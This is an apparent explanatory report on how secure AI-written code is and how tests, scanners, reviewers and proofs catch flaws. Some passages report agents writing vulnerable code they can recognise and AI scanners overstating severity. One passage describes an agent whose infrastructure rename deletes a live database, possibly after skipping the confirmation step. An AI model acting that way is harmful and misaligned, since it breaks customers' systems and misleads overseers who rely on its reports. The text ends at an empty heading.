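BaxBench avoids old vulnerabilities by having models write small web applications from scratch. It has 28 scenarios, each in 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each application and then attacks it, for example by sending input designed to read files outside the permitted folder. A successful attack proves that the application has a flaw, but an application that withstands every attack may still have a flaw that none of them targeted.

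When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs from each model. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a later published result in which 56% of Claude Opus 4.5's programs were both correct and secure. This is a large improvement, and more than double the best rates of correct and secure code on the benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities.

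The security company Veracode has found little improvement in its own tests. In its summer *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average model avoided the security flaw being tested in 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in both the first report a year earlier and the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the summer report, 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% the year before.

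Veracode uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages. Each task gives the model a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what belongs there. Veracode then checks the result with its own scanner. It doesn't routinely test whether the code works, but it checked a small sample by hand and found that code was extremely rarely secure only because it failed to do the job.

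| Weakness | Average share of tasks that pass the scan |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% |

The overall pass rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. With only the first two weaknesses, Veracode would have reported a pass rate of about 85%, and with only the last two, about 14%. Cross-site scripting means putting a user's text into a web page without neutralising it, so that it can run as code in other people's browsers. Log injection means letting a user's text add forged entries to a log. In both cases, whether a line is dangerous depends on where its data came from, and a model given only a single function often lacks that information.

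Veracode calls the low scores for these two weaknesses an architectural limitation of language models. Its test is poor evidence for that because it withholds the other files that would show where the data came from, which an agent in a real project can open. Veracode also sells the kind of scanner it recommends as a remedy. The flat average is still useful evidence of what models write when they complete a function without context. But the progress on BaxBench and the Endor Labs leaderboard suggests that security has not stalled in general.

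### SPLASH

The lowest current rates come from an October 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues, which presents SPLASH, a method for finding insecure working code. The study used 899 short tasks that have both functional and security tests: 819 Python tasks from the benchmark SecCodePLT, 64 tasks from CWEval, which also covers C and C++, and 16 that the researchers wrote. Eleven open-weight models and GPT-4.1-mini each produced six programs per task. Of the 64,137 programs that the researchers could measure, 38,774 worked, and 37% of those working programs (14,495) were insecure.

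Between 24% and 60% of the open-weight models' working programs were insecure, depending on the model, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rate was 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6% for Claude Opus 5, but these two attempted only 80 of the tasks, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others. Two agents left insecure code in 31% and 34% of their working solutions. They ran on small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their results can't be applied to products such as Claude Code.

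Differences between tasks explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while differences between models explained only 6%. The 6% figure would probably be higher if the two frontier models had attempted every task. Even so, the type of weakness a task involves predicts fairly well whether working code will be insecure, even without knowing which model will write it.

Models also produce these flaws consistently. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program that the same model wrote for that task at the same temperature was insecure too. A model's uncertainty does little to separate insecure programs from secure ones. Rahman and colleagues measured this separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found a score of 0.61 overall and 0.47 on CWEval. Asking the same model again or checking its uncertainty will therefore miss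 most of these flaws.

SPLASH works around this by having a model review the finished program. The reviewing model reads the code, with comments removed, under two instructions. One asks it to fix security problems, the other to improve readability and style, and both allow it to return the program unchanged. The researchers don't let it write anything. They calculate how probable it would be, under each instruction, for the reviewer to copy each token $c_t$ of the program. The "audit pressure" on that token is

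$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(c_t)$$

In one program, DeepSeek-Coder used Python's `eval` to calculate an expression typed by the user, which lets the user run any code. The style reviewer gave a 51% probability to the token that followed `eval`, while the security reviewer gave it less than 1% and favored a safer way of reading the input. The audit pressure at that token is at least $\ln(0.51/0.01) \approx 3.9$. If a check is missing, the pressure appears at the line where the security reviewer would have inserted it. SPLASH adds up the positive values in each statement and flags the statement with the highest total. Given several programs, it picks the one whose highest-scoring statement has the lowest total.

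When a model had written both secure and insecure solutions to a task, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. Asking the same reviewing model whether each solution contained a vulnerability worked equally well for this purpose. SPLASH also ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs. On a smaller sample, it picked a secure solution more often than GPT-5.6 Sol acting as a judge (77% against 68%, with overlapping margins of error), but the judge was better at finding the faulty line.

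The 74% applies only to combinations of model and task that produced both a secure and an insecure working program. The 11 open models and 899 tasks make almost 9,900 combinations, and only 1,305 met that condition. When all of a model's attempts at a task share the same flaw, picking the best one doesn't remove it.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Of the working programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, 8% were insecure in SPLASH and at least 66% were insecure in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests and how the researchers ran the model.

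Task size, the most obvious explanation for the difference between the two benchmarks, probably matters less than it seems. SPLASH tasks are single functions, while the other benchmark includes whole sections of a project. But Wu and colleagues found that code for the small versions of their tasks was no more secure than code for the large ones, although even the small versions sit inside real projects and need 155 lines on average.

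The choice of tasks looks more important. The 80 SPLASH tasks for frontier models cover well-known weaknesses such as SQL injection and poor password hashing. Every SusVibes task, by contrast, comes from a place where a human developer introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. Wu and colleagues went further and favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines in large projects. A rate of 70% or 80% on such tasks describes how agents handle difficult, security-critical work, not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, because much of that code has no security role.

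Some tests also enforce requirements that nobody stated. In SPLASH, 98% of the tasks for CWE-770, a failure to limit how much memory or other resources a user can consume, test a limit that the request never mentions. Wu and colleagues also found that models almost never secured code whose safety depended on an unstated policy. Salting passwords is nearly universal, so a model can reasonably be expected to do it without being told, but it has less basis for guessing who may see which customer's records. Attackers can exploit either omission, so an estimate of risk should include both. However, only the failure to follow a standard practice is clearly the model's mistake, and a better specification would prevent many of the other omissions.

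Agents also tend to write less secure code when a project's existing code is less secure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project. In 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks, similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other, for example because it checked that data would fit into memory. The rate of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the less secure version, and the largest gap was 49 points. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were affected.

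The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks where agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 points compared with having none. Insecure code whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little difference. The agents seem to imitate code that does a similar job, which is what developers usually want from them. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the vulnerable C and C++ code that way, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases.

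This may be the most useful result for a company with an old code base. Its agents could do worse there than they do on benchmarks, and fixing an old flaw also removes an example that agents would copy.

### Whether security instructions help

Lagonsin reports that in Kabanov's study, instructing the model to follow security best practice improved results on repository tasks by 1 to 8 percentage points. Telling the model to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

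More specific hints have produced mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tried telling agents which type of weakness a task involved, and also tried asking agents to identify it themselves. Security improved by only about 3 points, while the share of working code fell by as much as 7 points. On BaxBench, a reminder about the weaknesses being tested raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's code that was both correct and secure from 56% to 69%. That result is close to an upper limit for reminders, because in practice someone would have to know about the flaw before the model wrote it.

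*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* also tests a more practical option, in which the model receives the relevant security requirements from a database. The table adds up the results of its three runs of 28 BaxBench tasks each.

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 73 of 84 | 51 of 84 | 70% |
| Requirements from the database | 58 of 84 | 49 of 84 | 84% |
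| Reminder that matches the tests | 67 of 84 | 58 of 84 | 87% |

The database clearly improved the results in the last column, but the number of working and secure programs fell from 51 to 49 because fewer programs worked at all. The test is too small to draw conclusions from a difference of two programs. The *SoK* survey found the same pattern in a method that achieved the highest secure share of working code, often by breaking programs that had previously worked. This can still be a good trade for a team that prefers visible failures to hidden flaws.

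Making the model plan for attacks first has worked better. When Kabanov required a threat model (a list of what an attacker might try and how to stop it) before any code, the share of answers that were both working and secure rose to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review after the code was written raised it a little further. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

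These results suggest that models often write insecure code even when they can identify the flaw or the right defence. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of their own insecure solutions when asked to look for bugs. Warning them about existing code reduced how often they copied its flaws but did not stop it, and telling them to follow the project's style, as many teams routinely do, made the copying worse.

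Knowledge of secure coding still seems to help models write secure code. Across ten models, *SoK* reports a rank correlation between this knowledge and the joint rate of 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, the latter just short of statistical significance. With so few models, both correlations could simply reflect that stronger models do better in general.

### Comparison with human programmers

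None of these rates shows that models write less secure code than people. A comparison on SusVibes would be unfair to people, because the benchmark includes a task only if the original developers' code failed the security tests. Those developers would therefore score zero, below an agent with a joint rate of 24%. Another competent programmer might have avoided the flaw, and the benchmark leaves out all the features that developers wrote securely the first time, some of which a model might have got wrong.

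Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could not fairly compare models with developers because they did not recreate the situations in which developers introduce vulnerabilities. SecureVibeBench starts the agent where the developer started, but it includes only cases in which the developer introduced a vulnerability. A fair test would give a random sample of security-relevant tasks to developers and models under the same conditions, then run the same security tests on the code from both.

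Counting real vulnerabilities would avoid some of these problems, but most of the available counts come from code that models wrote for a study. In a study by the training company Secure Code Warrior, 16 models generated 1,760 complete code bases. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities per code base, 4.3 of them severe. The most common was writing sensitive information to log files. It is hard to tell whether 15 is a lot without knowing the size of the programs or having similar ones by human developers for comparison.

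Zhao and colleagues mention reports of AI-written software that stored access keys in plain text or had broken authentication, and attackers have exploited some of these flaws. These cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is. A useful count would need records of which lines a model wrote, and many projects don't keep them. It would also have to account for how much code models now write. If models write half of a company's code, about half of its new vulnerabilities would come from them even if their code were as secure as the code people write.

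## How well tests, scanners, models and people catch the mistakes

Code can pass its functional tests and still be insecure, so teams need other checks to keep insecure code out of production. Compilers, scanners, fuzzers, reviewers and mathematical proofs each detect some kinds of mistake and miss others almost completely.

### What each check can detect

The table compares how well the checks catch four mistakes. A "missing owner check" lets a logged-in customer open any other customer's invoice. A "memory error" is C code that writes past the end of its storage when an input is unusually long.

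| Check | Invented function | SQL injection | Missing owner check | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes in Java or Rust, not in Python | No | No | Rarely in C |
| Functional tests | If a test runs that line | If a test tries hostile input | If a test logs in as the wrong customer | If a test uses a long enough input |
| Static analysis | Often | Often | Only with a rule written for the project | Sometimes |
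| Fuzzing | If an input reaches that line | Rarely | No | Often |
| Model or human reviewer | Usually | Often | If the reviewer knows who may see what | Sometimes |
| Formal proof | If the proof covers that line | If the proven property excludes it | If the proven property excludes it | Yes, within the proof's limits |

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors and adds checks that stop the running program before others do damage, whereas C leaves this to the programmer. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented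 14 of them, or 17%. The other 67 would also have been in a Rust version.

Functional tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should always hold, such as "decoding an encoded file returns the original", and a program tries to break it with generated inputs. Models can help by proposing the rules. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers such rules from existing code. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages, though the researchers validated its findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

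Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. It misses flaws that produce no visible symptom, such as an unsalted password hash, and it can also fail to reach a flaw that would cause a crash. When Anthropic had Claude search for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, fuzzing and a direct reading of the code both found nothing significant. Claude then read the project's change history, found an earlier security-related change, and used it to find a vulnerability.

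### Why a missing check leaves nothing to match

Static analysis works well when the dangerous code is present. In an SQL injection, a user's input flows into a database query, and a scanner can follow that flow from one line to the next. The missing owner check is different:

```python
def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

The function should compare the invoice's owner with `user` before returning anything. The same two lines would be correct for a public price list. They are a vulnerability here because invoices are private, and nothing in the function indicates that. A scanner that flagged every database read without an owner check would flag most of a normal program.

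A team can give the scanner the missing fact by writing a custom rule, for example that every function returning customer data must first call `check_owner`. The scanner can then search for functions that don't. This works only for policies that somebody has written down, and only if the code follows the naming conventions the rule relies on.

Omissions can go unnoticed for many years. *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, describes a flaw caused by two missing lines in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Since 2005, PHP had failed to increase a lock counter before running a certain kind of user-written code. Calif found the omission with an AI audit procedure that it has since published.

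Scanners also miss some flaws of the kinds they are built to find. Rahman and colleagues found that scanners matched only 15% of the insecure programs in their SPLASH study. The security vendor Intruder describes an SQL injection flaw in Creative Mail, a WordPress plugin, that let attackers read the site's database. The developer used static analysis, but a mistake had hidden the faulty code from it.

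### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate check can flag too much, which is a problem in itself. Suppose 2% of a program's 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a reviewer finds 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reviewer would flag 16 vulnerable functions and 98 safe ones.

- Of the 20 vulnerable functions, the reviewer flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 safe functions, the reviewer flags 98.

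Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are right. Safe functions are so much more common that a small error rate on them outweighs a high success rate on the vulnerable ones. In general, if $b$ is the base rate (the share of functions that are vulnerable), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

The same reviewer would look far better on a typical benchmark. If half the functions were vulnerable, 89% of its alarms would be right. If 37% were vulnerable, the share of working programs in SPLASH that are insecure, 82% would be right. A vendor can therefore quote high accuracy on a balanced test set for a tool whose alarms are mostly false in ordinary code. The formula is also a reason to have a reviewer check login and payment code first, since flaws are probably more common there and more of the alarms would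 be right.

At 15 minutes per alarm, the team in the example would spend 28.5 hours checking all 114, including 24.5 hours on false alarms. That is under two hours per real flaw, which is worthwhile if a flaw could expose every customer's account. But people who have dismissed six alarms out of seven may start dismissing the seventh without much thought, which would lower the effective detection rate. The reviewer is right more often about the functions it does not flag. Of those 886 functions, 4 are vulnerable, or 0.45%, compared with 2% of all the functions.

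Reducing false alarms helps more than finding the last few flaws. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. A team can reduce false alarms by requiring a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. If a model can build a convincing reproducer for 75% of the real flaws it has flagged and 1% of the false ones, the team would receive about 13 reports, 12 of them correct. However, it would miss 8 of the 20 vulnerable functions instead of 4. It would also miss more of the flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as a weak password hash.

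### What the accuracy figures for current models measure

The largest published assessment of a current model's findings comes from Anthropic. During its Glasswing project, Claude Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the vulnerabilities it reported in open-source software as high or critical severity. According to longform.social, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these by May 2026. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. The model had therefore overrated the severity of 493 of the real flaws, almost a third.

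If Mythos Preview had worked with the same base rate and detection rate as the 1,000-function example, 90.6% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, or fewer than two false alarms among the 980 safe functions. The actual conditions were unknown, so this is only an indication of how much lower the false-alarm rate of such a process is than the 10% in the example.

Anthropic (2026), on the public dashboard for its vulnerability programme, calls the share of reviewed findings that turned out to be real the "true positive rate". This name can mislead, because in statistics it normally means the detection rate, the share of existing flaws that a test finds. Nobody can calculate the detection rate for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Anthropic's rate also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decided not to fix. In November the company lowered several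 of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because many findings were duplicates.

Measuring detection requires code whose flaws are already known, which Sun and colleagues had in their study of copied vulnerabilities. The agents spotted flaws in their own code 69.9% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on secure solutions, because an agent that called everything insecure would score 100%.

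At least some of the flaws that models report in heavily tested software are real. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

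### How curl's view of AI reports changed

Few projects have received as many AI-assisted vulnerability reports, both good and bad, as curl, which has an estimated thirty billion installations and publishes detailed accounts of the reports it receives. For a long time, the problem was people who asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and forwarded the answer. Stenberg's *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports of nonexistent flaws in functions with made-up names. Other reports treated any use of the C function `strcpy` as a vulnerability, although the function, which copies text without checking its length, is dangerous only in some places. The reports were long and elaborate, and the maintainers had to check every claim by hand. The project eventually closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports.

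Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the rapid change to around March 2026 and calls the period since then "high quality chaos". In one week in April, the team still confirmed only one of the seven reports it received, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Many of the other reports that spring concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that their quality was "way higher than ever before" and that the workload had begun to worry his wife.

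After Mythos Preview examined curl in May, Stenberg doubted that the model was much better than earlier tools, in a passage that a commenter quotes in Hacker News' *Project Glasswing*. The curl project does use such tools itself, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* lists four of them, including Codex Security and GitHub Copilot.

By autumn, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared, and he objected to people who still told him to "ignore the slop". All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI in some way, and ignoring them would have left real vulnerabilities in place. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought its October release forward because one report revealed a rather significant flaw.

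The most precise figures come from a scan that curl had requested from Anthropic. On November 5, the company's OSS Scanner service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The opposite of the truth | 1 |

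The scanner's reports identified a real problem 91% of the time and a vulnerability 11% of the time. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap exists because curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level. The last report in the table was the worst kind of error because it advised curl to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

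Many AI bug reports now describe bugs that occur only with sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. An attacker can exploit a bug that needs unusual input, but in a library such as curl's, the application's developer usually chooses the options, and the attacker can't change them. Such a bug may be real yet have almost no chance of causing harm.

Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. A nonsense report takes time to dismiss, but a correct one also needs a fix, a test and perhaps a public advisory. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws before users can update.

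### The PHP flaws

On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, both rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The Hacker News explains that the flaws were in PHP itself, so a website was exposed even if its own code was secure. Testing, scanning or reviewing the website's code could not have revealed them.

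OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one of two PHP flaws, while the security company Wiz independently found and reported both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) dates Calif's discovery to August. OpenAI, Wiz and others then verified the findings, and the companies tried to keep them secret until the fixes were ready, but details leaked a day early.

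The flaws had existed for decades, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Tom's Hardware describes one as a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers in the headline of *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, presumably counting from when somebody first noticed it. Wiz's researchers said exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Sabin notes that many security researchers had been sceptical of AI-generated reports because so many had been trivial or wrong.

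GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to guess on factual questions did little harm here because other people could verify the result. An exploit that takes over a test server proves the flaw exists, no matter how unreliable the model is about other things.

AI did not necessarily succeed where human auditors failed, because the auditors may never have examined the faulty lines in PHP. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024, spending two months on manual review, testing and an analysis of likely attacks. But The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) states that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The auditors also spent much of their time on false alarms, because scanners produced thousands of possible issues for experts to sort (PHP Architect, 2025). A model's main advantage may be that a project can afford to have it read all the code several times.

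### AI-written patches

Fixing vulnerabilities has not kept up with finding them. Anthropic said in May that a major challenge was that vulnerabilities are easier to find than to fix, and that maintainers had become a bottleneck (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*). Models can also write patches, but someone has to decide whether a patch is right.

The results on curl were mediocre. Several of the scanner's 45 reports included a proposed patch. Some patches needed almost no changes, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Of the 41 real problems, 11 were still open when Stenberg described the results.

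OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme puts security engineers between the model and the maintainers. In its first week in June, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits, working with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 pull requests across 19 projects, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). These figures don't measure how many patches the maintainers accepted or how many fully removed the flaw.

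Detection is easier to measure when the flaws are planted. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. The models they used are now more than a year old.

A patch can pass every available test and still leave the flaw in place. Suppose a download page lets an attacker read private files by putting `../` ("go up one folder") in the file name. A model adds a line that rejects any name containing `../`. The attacker's original request now fails, ordinary downloads still work, and all the tests pass. But the attacker may still be able to reach the private file by encoding the same characters or giving the file's full path. A sound patch would determine which file the request refers to and check that it is inside the permitted folder. Both patches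 pass if the only security test is the original attack.

Human developers make this mistake too, and AI has made it easier to exploit. Stenberg says that as soon as curl publishes a fix, many researchers give it to their models and ask for similar mistakes nearby or for cases the fix missed. A team can do the same before release. This is probably one of the better uses of a second model, because the team can add any new attack the model finds to its tests.

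### What human review still catches

Some companies have decided that people should no longer review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Other companies require a person to approve every change. The disagreement is partly about capacity, since models can produce changes faster than people can read them.

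The best-known early experiment on people and AI-written code casts doubt on human judgement as a safeguard. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Codex is now very old and current models write much safer code, but the overconfidence may well persist because it concerns how people respond to fluent code.

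More recent evidence from real companies describes how much review takes place. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. Ten months later, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
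| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the percentages and the total use the same baseline, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold ($3.1 \times 32\% \div 11\%$). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment.

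*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in human review in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use. Human comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, with declines for both kinds of change. By contrast, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. Both results can be right if the developers who use AI most also work in places with less review.

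None of this appears to have visibly lowered quality at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss defects and incidents.

Reverts are an especially poor measure of security. Developers revert a change when they notice that it broke something, but a missing owner check causes no visible failure. Customers can still see their own invoices, and an attacker who reads everyone else's has no reason to report it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of which are reverts of visible failures. If the number of changes with a hidden vulnerability doubles from 5 to 10, the revert rate remains 2%. Even when someone discovers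 an old vulnerability, developers usually write a new fix instead of reverting the change, because other code now depends on it. The PHP flaws went unfixed for decades and would have added nothing to PHP's revert rate in that time.

The revert rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality. He et al. note that a rapid rise in new changes dilutes it, and that the company may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written. A company could measure the escape rate of human review by planting known flaws in a sample of changes, counting how many the reviewers miss, and removing those before release. Neither of the two company-scale studies did this.

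### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification replaces testing with proof, which can establish that a whole class of bugs is absent rather than find individual bugs, as Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) explain in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*. A small program called a proof checker confirms each logical step, which makes formal verification an unusually good fit for language models. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Few projects had proofs because experts used to take years to write them.

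In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length. The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, where each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass an input to the library's functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the property that Claude proved for 239 of these programs:

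$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

"Exits normally" means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition in the code that should always be true).

A fuzzer runs the same programs but can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ different 16-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the verification work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude sometimes had to patch a library first because the property it was trying to prove was false.

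The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the library code that the 239 test programs can reach. An application may call other functions, or call the same ones in a different order.
- It applies to single-threaded programs, so it does not exclude errors that occur when two parts of a program run at once.
- It concerns code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most servers and laptops use other types, for which a compiler produces different code.
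- It relies on a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system, and an error in that model could make the guarantee wrong.
- It doesn't establish that the library gives the right answer, only that it gives one without crashing.

The last limit matters most for the kinds of insecure code that language models often write. Even if someone proved that the two-line invoice function never crashes, it would still show every customer's invoices to everyone. To rule out that flaw, someone would have to specify that customers may see only their own invoices, and define precisely what counts as a customer, an invoice and seeing one. A checker can confirm that a proof matches this specification, but not that the specification matches what the company wanted.

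The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to prove the theorems in one of its own papers. This exposed a technical error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. One protocol had a slightly weaker privacy property than the paper claimed. Claude could produce the proofs with little human involvement, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the "trusted base", the definitions and statements that people have to check, was harder to write than the proofs.

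## When an AI agent carries out its own mistake

When an agent runs a command on a live system, the command takes effect before any compiler, scanner or reviewer can examine it. Unless there is another check in between, close to 100% of the agent's mistaken commands reach the system.

Suppose a model wrongly assumes that a database holds only test data. In a chat, it suggests clearing the database, and a developer who knows better ignores the suggestion. An agent that makes the same assumption runs the command, and the developer learns of the mistake only after the data is deleted. Reading the command rarely reveals the mistake, because `DROP TABLE customers` works the same way on a test database and a live one. The mistake is about which database the agent is connected to, and that often depends on a settings file that nobody has open.

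An AI agent normally has the permissions of whoever launched it. Those permissions are less suitable for an agent that can run dozens of commands a minute than for a person who types a few an hour and hesitates before some of them. Any key in a file the agent can read gives it further access, even if nobody meant the agent to use that key.

### How renaming a database can delete it

*A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that tidies up names in a company's infrastructure files, which schedules the production database for deletion. The scenario comes from the founders of Encore, which sells an alternative way of managing infrastructure, but it follows from how Terraform works.

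Suppose a file describes the database behind the password-reset page in a block that begins like this:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "db" {
```

The word `db` is a label that only Terraform uses. An agent changes it to `accounts`, which is clearer, and updates every reference to it. Then someone runs Terraform:

1. Terraform reads its state file, which links each label to a real resource. The state file links `aws_db_instance.db` to the live database.
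2. The edited files no longer contain `aws_db_instance.db`, so Terraform schedules the live database for deletion.
3. The files do contain `aws_db_instance.accounts`, which has no entry in the state file, so Terraform schedules a new database under that label.
4. Terraform prints its plan, which ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".
5. If a person types `yes`, or the agent has used the option that skips this question, Terraform makes both changes. The new database matches the files and contains no customers.

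Every line the agent wrote is valid, and nothing in it is invented. The false assumption is that the label is cosmetic, which would be true of a variable in an ordinary program. To rename the database safely, the agent has to add a `moved` block that tells Terraform the old and new labels refer to the same resource:

```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.db
  to   = aws_db_instance.accounts
}
```

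The plan then shows nothing to add or destroy.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting, which blocks deletion, doesn't help here because it belongs to the block in the file, and no block with the old label remains once the label changes. Deletion protection in the cloud account does work, because Amazon's servers reject the request regardless of what the files contain.

In Smith's scenario, a reviewer skims a long plan and approves it. Encore guards against this by keeping a database whose description has disappeared from the code until a person confirms the deletion. Terraform users can get much of the same protection by having the pipeline export the plan as structured data and reject any plan that deletes a database, even if the reviewer missed the deletion.

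### Replit, July 2025

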